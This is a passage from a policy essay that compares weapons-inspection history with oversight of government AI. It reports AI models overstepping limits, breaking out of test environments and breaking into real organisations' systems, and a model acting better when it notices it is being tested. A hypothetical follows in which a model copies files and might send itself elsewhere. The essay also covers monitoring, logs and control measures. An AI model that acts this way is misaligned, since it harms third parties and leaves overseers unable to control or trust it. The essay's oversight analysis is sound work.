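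No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the UK government's guide, which officials have revised since 2023. No request had been publicly reported by December 2026. Several countries have practised challenge inspections, and the OPCW completed a trial inspection in the United States in 2001. The United States has accused Iran of violating the treaty but has never requested a challenge inspection.

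An accuser has several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. Its evidence may come from a spy whom the request would expose. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government will say it has been cleared, and it may demand an inspection in return. The accuser can also take a gentler step under the Chemical Weapons Convention by asking the Executive Council to clarify a suspicious situation. If it still has doubts after 60 days, it can request a special meeting of all members.

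*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites. The previous November, the OPCW had visited one of the three, a research centre at Barzah, and seen no banned activity. Another inspection might also have found nothing, but it would have left the buildings and their records intact for later investigators.

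### What Congress exempted

The US Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. This provision is still in the US Code. The CWC itself gives no such right. It lets a host country protect its security through managed access, but the country must still let inspectors in.

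The 1998 law also barred inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory outside the United States. American laboratories can do the tests, but a foreign government that suspected the United States of cheating would have to trust an American result.

Owners may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government needs a warrant. For a routine visit, a judge must issue one promptly if the site meets the treaty's criteria. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause that a crime has occurred. An accusing state might have to share secret intelligence with an American court to meet that standard.

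Other limits protect companies. Inspectors may not see financial, pricing or research data unless the treaty requires it. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, presumably because companies feared that inspections would lead to pollution fines.

Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because the US Constitution protects private property against unreasonable searches and a treaty can't remove that protection. The president's power to refuse inspections is much harder to defend, because any other country could copy it. The United States would be very unlikely to accept a Russian law that let the Kremlin turn inspectors away from a suspected nerve-agent laboratory. If Congress wrote the same exemption into an AI agreement, presidents would probably use it for the military data centres that other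 countries most wanted to inspect.

### Russia's declared stockpile and Salisbury

CWC members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023. Few arms control agreements have achieved as much. Russia's share was about 40,000 tonnes, and the OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all of it.

On March 4, 2018, a little over five months later, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury. They had been poisoned with a Novichok, one of the family of nerve agents that Vil Mirzayanov had disclosed in 1992. Both survived, as did a police officer who was also poisoned. But a local man later found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died that July.

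Britain asked the OPCW for help, and OPCW experts collected their own samples. In April 2018 they confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. They did not say who had made it, because that was outside their task. Russia denied involvement, but a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack.

The OPCW correctly certified that Russia had destroyed the 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared, but Russia had never declared any Novichok and kept a small amount. The CIA's shellfish toxin had escaped destruction in 1970 in the same way. Britain did not request a challenge inspection, and no state had ever requested one before. Britain would have needed to know which Russian laboratory to name, and a few grams of poison could easily have been moved before inspectors arrived.

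### What Syria left out

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. It told the OPCW that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, the Associated Press (2026) reports. By 2014, the OPCW had verified that the declared stockpile was destroyed. But *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) notes that President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons.

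OPCW inspectors suspected early on that the declaration was incomplete. For more than ten years they asked about gaps and contradictions, and the Syrian government kept changing its answers. In 2020 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the OPCW staff's first formal finding that a member had used chemical weapons. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but neither the finding nor the suspension made Assad reveal the missing weapons.

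Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. By June 2026 it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026, inspectors began visiting high-priority sites that Assad had never declared. The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered* reports that Syrian teams working with the OPCW found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta.

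The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria had already regained its vote, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported in July.

*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that his country can ever produce a completely accurate declaration of its chemical weapons. After Assad fell, Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons from extremists, which has made the search harder. The OPCW also had to evacuate its team in March 2026 because of the war with Iran. Russia, Assad's former ally, told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and questioned how quickly it was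 assigning blame.

The OPCW's experts had correctly doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014, but they could not search the country without its government's cooperation. After the government changed, they got answers within 18 months that they had sought for a decade. An AI inspectorate could be in the same position for years, knowing that a state's account of its computing is inconsistent but unable to visit the sites where it could find out why.

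In November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the work in Syria may stop. A government that can withhold its dues can get rid of international inspectors without dismissing them.

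### How UN inspectors caught Iraq

The UN inspectors who went to Iraq in 1991 had powers that no CWC inspector has had. Iraq had just lost the Gulf War, and the Security Council made the removal of its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, fly over the country, question staff, copy documents and install cameras. Sanctions on Iraqi oil would remain until the inspectors were satisfied.

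Iraq obstructed international inspectors despite their right to unlimited access. In September 1991, Iraqi soldiers held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give back documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq also denied that it had ever had an offensive biological programme. When inspectors visited its main biological weapons factory, Al Hakam, in 1991, Iraqi officials said that it made animal feed. Even with unlimited access, the inspectors could not prove otherwise, because the equipment could have served either purpose.

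The breakthrough came from trade records. The inspectors learned from supplier countries that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, mostly in 1988. Growth medium is a nutrient mixture that laboratories use to grow bacteria, and hospitals need small amounts of it to diagnose infections. Iraq said the medium was for its hospitals, but they used less than 200 kg a year, so the imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries. The medium had also arrived in much bigger containers than a hospital would want.

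The inspectors then looked for the medium but could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. Iraqi officials said they had distributed it to regional hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it. In April 1995 the inspectors told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used the missing medium to make biological weapons. On July 1 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied having put them in weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads and handed over a large collection of documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a chicken farm. The inspectors had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

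The accounting had already led Iraq to admit that the programme existed when Kamel defected. His defection, which people often credit with exposing the programme, revealed much of the rest.

The same method later contributed to a disastrous mistake. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who then led the UN inspectors, reported that Iraq had omitted about 650 kg of growth medium from its latest declaration. He did not claim that Iraq still had weapons. But the American and British governments treated gaps like this as evidence of hidden stocks and invaded that March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had kept poor records of the destruction. A gap in the accounts is a good reason to ask questions and inspect, but it can't show what happened to the missing material.

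### Checks for an AI agreement

No international agreement yet provides for inspecting AI. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five sets of international security agreements and concluded that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification because AI could have such great strategic value. They expect governments to accept checks only as intrusive as the perceived danger warrants. Researchers have proposed several kinds of check, most of which resemble a stage of a chemical inspection.

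| Proposal for AI | Matching stage of a CWC inspection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | Declaration and site selection | Misses smuggled or secretly made chips |
| Records of training runs | Review of records, sampling | Checking them may expose secret data |
| Visits to data centres | Notice and on-site inspection | The model can leave before inspectors arrive |
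| Secure evaluation of models | Managed access, restricted sample tests | Both sides must trust the testing machine |

A register would track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, and inspectors would compare it with the machines they found there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines a global register with audits, reviews of computing logs and identity checks on buyers. Its authors want the option of halting very large training runs altogether, and one of them works for the campaign group PauseAI. They prefer to limit computing because it can be measured, while tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. They mention 10^25 operations as a possible initial ceiling for a training run. Any ceiling would need regular revision, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for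 a given ability.

Inspectors would also need to know what the registered chips had been doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and match them to the declared runs. They would also rerun a few short stretches of training to check whether training on the declared data turned one copy of the model into the next.

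Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a site has 70,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for an undeclared run. The chance that a randomly chosen chip was not used in the run is 69/70. If inspectors read the fingerprints on 200 chips, the chance that none of them was used is about (69/70)^200, or 6%, so the inspectors would have a 94% chance of catching the run. This assumes that nobody can wipe or forge the fingerprints, and chips would need new security features to guarantee that. Rerunning the training is harder for a military model, because foreign inspectors would need some access to the training data, which might consist of intercepted messages.

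Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow offer a useful alternative to the short CWC inspection. Under the first START treaty, as Wasil and colleagues describe, each side permanently stationed inspectors at some of the other's sites, where they checked every vehicle big enough to carry a banned item. Inspectors posted outside a data centre could count the racks of chips going in and out without seeing any software, but they could not stop a model from leaving over the network. Such arrangements depend on political goodwill. The later New START treaty dropped permanent monitoring, and Russia halted its inspections in August 2022.

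Secure evaluation would let inspectors test a model without obtaining a copy of it. The host would load the model onto a sealed machine that both sides had examined, the inspectors would load their secret questions, and the machine would release only an agreed type of result, such as a score. The CWC's restricted sample test similarly shows only whether a listed chemical is present. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international experts built devices that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. The devices were never used under a treaty, partly because each side worried that the other could tamper with them.

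An AI agreement could not simply copy the CWC's rules on managed access, which let a host cover its computers and log them off. Inspectors at a chemical plant usually don't need to see the computers, but those in a military data centre contain what inspectors would need to check. The CWC also bans chemical weapons completely, so a host has no lawful weapon to protect from inspectors, whereas a military AI model could be legal and still be among the country's most closely guarded secrets.

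### Computing power as growth medium

Inspectors applying the method used in Iraq to AI would compare the computing power a government has acquired with the uses it declares. Suppose a defence ministry has bought 10,000 advanced chips and says it uses them only to run an office assistant for its staff. If each chip can do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they can do about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day.

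Models process text in word fragments called tokens, and each token takes roughly two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model's weights). If a million employees each use 5,000 tokens a day on a model with 100 billion parameters, the assistant needs 10^21 operations a day, or about 0.3% of the site's capacity. Running a model for many users is less efficient than training one, so the true share might be ten times higher, or about 3%. The other 97% would still be unexplained, and the ministry could use it to finish a secret training run of 10^25 operations in about a month.

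Inspectors could do this calculation with sales records and electricity bills. As in Iraq, suppliers would be the best source of information. One company in Taiwan still makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The method would work less well against a country that could make enough chips of its own.

A ministry could also explain its spare computing capacity much more easily than Iraq could explain 39 tonnes of growth medium. Militaries use powerful computers to forecast weather, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions, and they may keep thousands of chips idle for use in a war. Any of these explanations could be true, but the ministry would refuse to prove most of them to foreign inspectors, because doing so would mean showing them some of its most sensitive work.

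Chips are also reusable, unlike growth medium. Iraq could not put its medium back once inspectors had found it missing, but a data centre's operators can train a secret model in March and have every chip running the office assistant again when inspectors arrive in April. Inspectors would therefore need a trustworthy record of each chip's use over time, which is why the proposals for fingerprints and logs matter.

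Even with a perfect record of a ministry's computing, inspectors would not detect the adaptation of commercial models, because it takes too little computing to stand out from routine work. The ministry could also rent capacity from a commercial data centre, where its work would be mixed with that of thousands of other customers.

For large training runs, inspectors might learn more by checking how the chips are connected. Training a big model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, while an office assistant can run on small, separate groups. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposals include limits on these connections. A ministry that wanted only an office assistant could agree to keep its chips in small groups, and inspectors could check the cables without reading any files.

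## What carries over to AI and what does not

AI chips are physical objects, like artillery shells and vials of spores, so inspectors can count them, but the model that runs on the chips is a file. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that effective controls mostly focus on a technology's physical parts. Vermeer judged none of the four a perfect match for AI. The secret weapons programmes are not a perfect match either, and the differences help some overseers and hinder others.

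### How a model differs from a pathogen

An engineer can copy a model more easily than the CIA's scientists hid their toxin, and the original stays unchanged, so a later check will find nothing missing. This weakens every overseer who relies on counting stocks or watching their destruction, including an international inspectorate like the OPCW, as well as a regulator that tracks transfers between laboratories.

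But a model file does not change in storage, which helps testers. Damaged anthrax spores stored at Dugway, by contrast, may have recovered. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own, and Anthropic has to replace it with a new model to improve it. A model that passed a test in March is the same model in September unless somebody has swapped the file, although its instructions and tools may have changed.

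The accidents at Sverdlovsk and Skull Valley came to light because people died at the first and sheep at the second. When a surveillance model picks out the wrong people, the only effect may be that officials question some travellers more often at airports, and those travellers cannot tell whether a model, an informer or chance was responsible. A targeting model's mistakes can kill, but from the ground a wrongly chosen target looks much the same whether a person or a model chose it. This hampers reporters, courts and legislators most, because they usually start from visible harm. An inspector general who can read the agency's records depends less on such evidence.

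AI also changes faster than most overseers work. GAO's audit of Pentagon AI took two years, while the Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers in just over six months. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Vincent and other reporters that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". A slow auditor may describe a system that nobody uses any more. A regulator that licenses each model before use would keep up better, because every replacement would need its own license. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it, so the regulator could join that review.

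A model may also notice that it is being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, and may then behave better than it otherwise would. Spores do not respond to inspection in this way. Test results are therefore less reliable for the Pentagon's test office and for any regulator that grants licences based on trials alone, and records of what a model did in ordinary use become more valuable.

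The main advantage of AI for overseers is that a computer can record every instruction it receives and every action it takes. Nathan Gordon kept no log of the CIA's storeroom, and the MKULTRA scientists wrote down very little. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, but an inspector general with the right clearance could ask for them and review the highest-scoring prompts first. Logs help inspectors, auditors and regulators far more than they help the public, because the agency that holds them can classify or delete them.

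### When company models left their test environments

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

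In the tests, models tried to break into practice targets. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran them with an outside partner, Irregular, and that the incidents went back to April. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. As is standard in this kind of test, all three ran without the safeguards built into Anthropic's public versions.

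This kind of containment failure is easy to overlook. The models were supposed to break into computers, so a successful break-in may have looked like a good test result. The earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, although the evidence was in the test records all along.

A test can go wrong even when its internet access is approved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. An inspector who checked only whether the connection was approved would have missed these actions.

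Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to scan 141,000 transcripts, also missed an incident. The company disclosed this fourth incident in September, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more.

Such failures would be hard for people to find by reading samples. If each of the four incidents filled one transcript, an inspector who read 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have less than a 3% chance of seeing any of them. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would have to read about 53% of the transcripts, or some 74,000 (solving (1 − *f*)^4 = 0.05, where *f* is the fraction she reads). Overseers will therefore need software to search the logs, and they should expect it to miss some failures.

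Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. That gives METR much better access than the CDC had after the 2018 spill at Fort Detrick, which the Army laboratory investigated itself. But Anthropic chose its investigator, and the agreement lasts only eight weeks unless both sides extend it.

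Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published its own failure. Staff on compartmented projects in different agencies would not normally hear about each other's accidents. If both projects had copied the same faulty set-up, one team could find and fix the fault while the other kept using it.

### The supplier as a check

The weapons programmes had no close counterpart to today's AI companies. The US Army and Biopreparat made their own weapons agents, and the firms that sold Iraq its growth medium had no say in how Iraq used it. Government AI usually starts as the product of a company that knows its model's weaknesses, has many other customers and can decline a sale.

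The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of how much such a company can restrain a government. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses".

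On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" and gave it three days to drop the limits. If it did not, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

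The Pentagon had some good arguments. A commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission during an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but thinks a supplier of critical software should not reserve control over lawful military uses. Voters can also replace a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

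Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27, though the Pentagon remained free to buy from another company. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could secretly alter or disable its models during a war. It later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he treated it as a danger.

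The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, from 2018, and challenges to that designation go to a federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority found "ample support" for the designation because restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation.

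The ruling could make other suppliers more cautious. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were enough to justify the label. Every AI model is somewhat unpredictable, so under this reasoning avoiding the label depends heavily on staying in the government's favour. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, also warns of new uncertainty for contractors.

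On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

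Whoever wins in court, Anthropic was poorly placed to monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company could not see the department's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery. The two prohibitions were only contract terms, so they would not have technically prevented a unit from ignoring them. Anthropic was also exposed to financial pressure, and gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

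A supplier has two real means of influence. It can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and the model may keep refusing them on a closed network where the company can't see how it is used. This is probably why the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". A supplier can also threaten to withhold its next model. That threat matters when the model is clearly better than its rivals, and news reports in April 2026 indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model only weeks after Trump's ban. Michael has since said that relying on one company's model was a mistake and that the Pentagon will use several, which would weaken the threat.

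### Objections to the comparison

Known failures are a biased sample, so they cannot show how often secret research goes wrong. Historians study the secrets that came out, and few people write about a laboratory where inspectors found little wrong for thirty years. The best-hidden accidents are also missing, so it is unclear whether the known cases make failure look more or less common than it is.

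The historical cases can still show how an overseer comes to miss something, and a single well-documented case may be enough to show it. An inspector who works from a list will not find a stock that the list omits, however often such omissions occur. The cases also include oversight that worked, such as the CDC's halt at Fort Detrick. For AI, logs could eventually provide the missing incident rates. Anthropic's four known incidents in 141,000 transcripts amount to about one in 35,000, although this rate applies only to cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards.

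A second objection is that most military AI is not a weapon of mass destruction. This is true and a good reason not to license all 378 of the Pentagon's reported uses. Vermeer suggests fitting the controls to the type of AI. Systems that could do broad harm and need a lot of money and hardware might suit controls like those on nuclear technology. Systems with minimal risks might need little more regulation than the internet has. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he thinks genetic engineering is a better model.

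But many of the historical failures did not involve mass casualties either. MKULTRA and the Edgewood experiments harmed people one at a time, and secrecy protected the people responsible just as well. A faulty surveillance model could kill no one and still wrong many more people than MKULTRA did.

Supporters of rapid adoption also worry that oversight will make the United States lose its lead over China. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a 2025 White House plan that treated AI as a race and regulation as a barrier to winning it. If a rival gained a decisive military advantage during a halt as long as the one at Fort Detrick, the halt would have been a terrible mistake. In wartime, even a short delay could lead to deaths.

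Much useful oversight is quick. Anthropic published its first three incidents a week after it began looking for them. Oversight is also only one of the things that slow the Pentagon down. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, and blamed missing features such as the ability to build AI agents. The department also chose to spend months replacing a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities". The administration became somewhat more cautious in June 2026, which Klare attributes partly to evidence that advanced models had circumvented their guardrails. A sensible compromise is to do the slow checks before a system enters service and only the fast ones during operations.

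### Safety features for a state AGI project

The case for copying the stricter controls on weapons is strongest for a state project to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government could reduce the danger if it took direct control of AGI development. It takes no position on whether the government should do so. Four of its seven proposals concern oversight: duties to report danger, procedures for pausing, a board with legal powers, and separate teams for audit and risk monitoring. The other three are a division to plan for crises with rival states, a project to develop ways of verifying treaties, and limits on how far AI may take over the AGI project's research.

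Technical teams would have to report at regular intervals, whenever the project increased its computing by a set factor, and whenever a model showed any ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to carry critical intelligence to the president. Within a year, CRITIC had cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from 9.5 hours to under an hour. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel outside her chain of command, and a representative could speak for her to keep her anonymous.

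Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run, as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. She would contact a designated colleague, who would carry out the order and have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. She would then have about an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If the threat was credible, the board and a senior White House official would be told within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, but she thinks the damage would be limited because longer pauses would need senior approval.

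| Overseer | Would it learn of the danger? | Could it check the facts? | Could it stop the work? | Would it be safe from pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Usually first | Yes, for their own part of the project | Yes, briefly | Partly, through anonymity and legal protection |
| Board | Yes, from reports and at each checkpoint | Partly, since the project's teams write the safety case | Yes | Depends on the law that creates it |
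| Special inspector general | Probably | Yes, with enough AI experts | No | No, the president could dismiss the inspector |
| Risk monitoring team | Yes | Partly, because no reliable method exists | No | No, it belongs to the project |

The proposal's main strength is that the board could stop a model's development or use. A supermajority of the board would have to approve the model before training began, after the first stage of training, before staff used it and before it got access to more systems. At each point, the technical teams would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe. No inspector general or auditor of American military AI has comparable authority.

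Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president appoint members of the oversight board with Senate approval, much like members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But President Trump dismissed a member of that commission in June 2025, so this may not protect the board from the president. Congress could pass a law allowing the president to remove board members only for misconduct, though the president might challenge it in court. Requiring the board to tell Congress whenever it stopped the project or was overruled would also help, since the proposal sends urgent reports to the board, the White House and the project's own teams, but not to Congress.

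The board would also oversee only the project Congress created it for. It would have no authority over an intelligence agency that adapted a commercial model elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose an intelligence agency trains a model to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. Sixty people are cleared for the project. At 11 p.m. on a Monday, during an automated test, a misconfigured machine connects the model to a classified network that several agencies share. The model enters another agency's personnel database and copies some files. At 8:30 the next morning, an engineer reads the results and sees the names of computers that were not part of the test.

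The table follows the case under the public American rules of December 2026.

| Who | When they would probably learn | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff of the shared network | Overnight, if their software flags the traffic | Cut the connection |
| Engineer | Tuesday morning | End the test, if her managers allow it |
| Project manager | Tuesday morning | Halt the project and preserve the logs |
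| Head of the agency | When the manager decides to report it | Close the project |
| Inspector general | When somebody complains | Investigate and recommend |
| Intelligence committees | Up to three weeks after a complaint that the inspector finds credible | Question officials and later cut funds |
| Company that supplied the original model | When the agency tells it | Warn other customers |
| Public | Perhaps never | Nothing |

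The model had nine and a half hours before the engineer read the results, far longer than it would have needed to send a copy of itself to another machine. The engineer and everyone below them in the table would therefore have been too late to prevent this, however honest and well informed. Only the security staff or an automatic cut-off could have acted in time.

The security staff would see an intruder but would not be cleared for the compartment. They might suspect a foreign spy and spend days looking for one. If they phoned the project, the manager might say only that the traffic came from an authorised test, even though the authorisation did not cover the break-in.

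What happens next depends mostly on the manager. He can honestly describe the event as a configuration error that his team has fixed. NSPM-11's published text does not require him to report it to anyone outside the agency, and he could lose his job for giving a frank account. Dugway's leaders played down their laboratory's incidents in similar circumstances. If the engineer goes to the inspector general, the manager may argue that a technical mistake is not an "urgent concern" under the whistleblower law. The inspector could still investigate, but might need weeks to get access to the compartment's computers.

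The outcome would be better under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules. The engineer could stop the work herself at 8:31, the audit and risk teams would have her reasons by about 9:30, and the board could hear of it that afternoon. But stopping the project would not delete a copy the model had already sent elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends keeping the data centre physically separate from other networks, but in this example that separation failed.

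Fairly cheap precautions would have changed the outcome more. The test machine could have shut down automatically when it contacted any address that was not on an approved list. The same contact could have triggered an alert to a cleared official outside the project and sent a copy of the logs to a computer where the project's staff could not edit them. The manager would then have had much less control over who found out.

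The official who received the alert would also need to ask whether other projects had the same faulty configuration. Anthropic could check its own tests because it had read OpenAI's announcement. Inside the government, someone with access to every compartment would have to warn the other projects, and no public rule gives anyone that duty.
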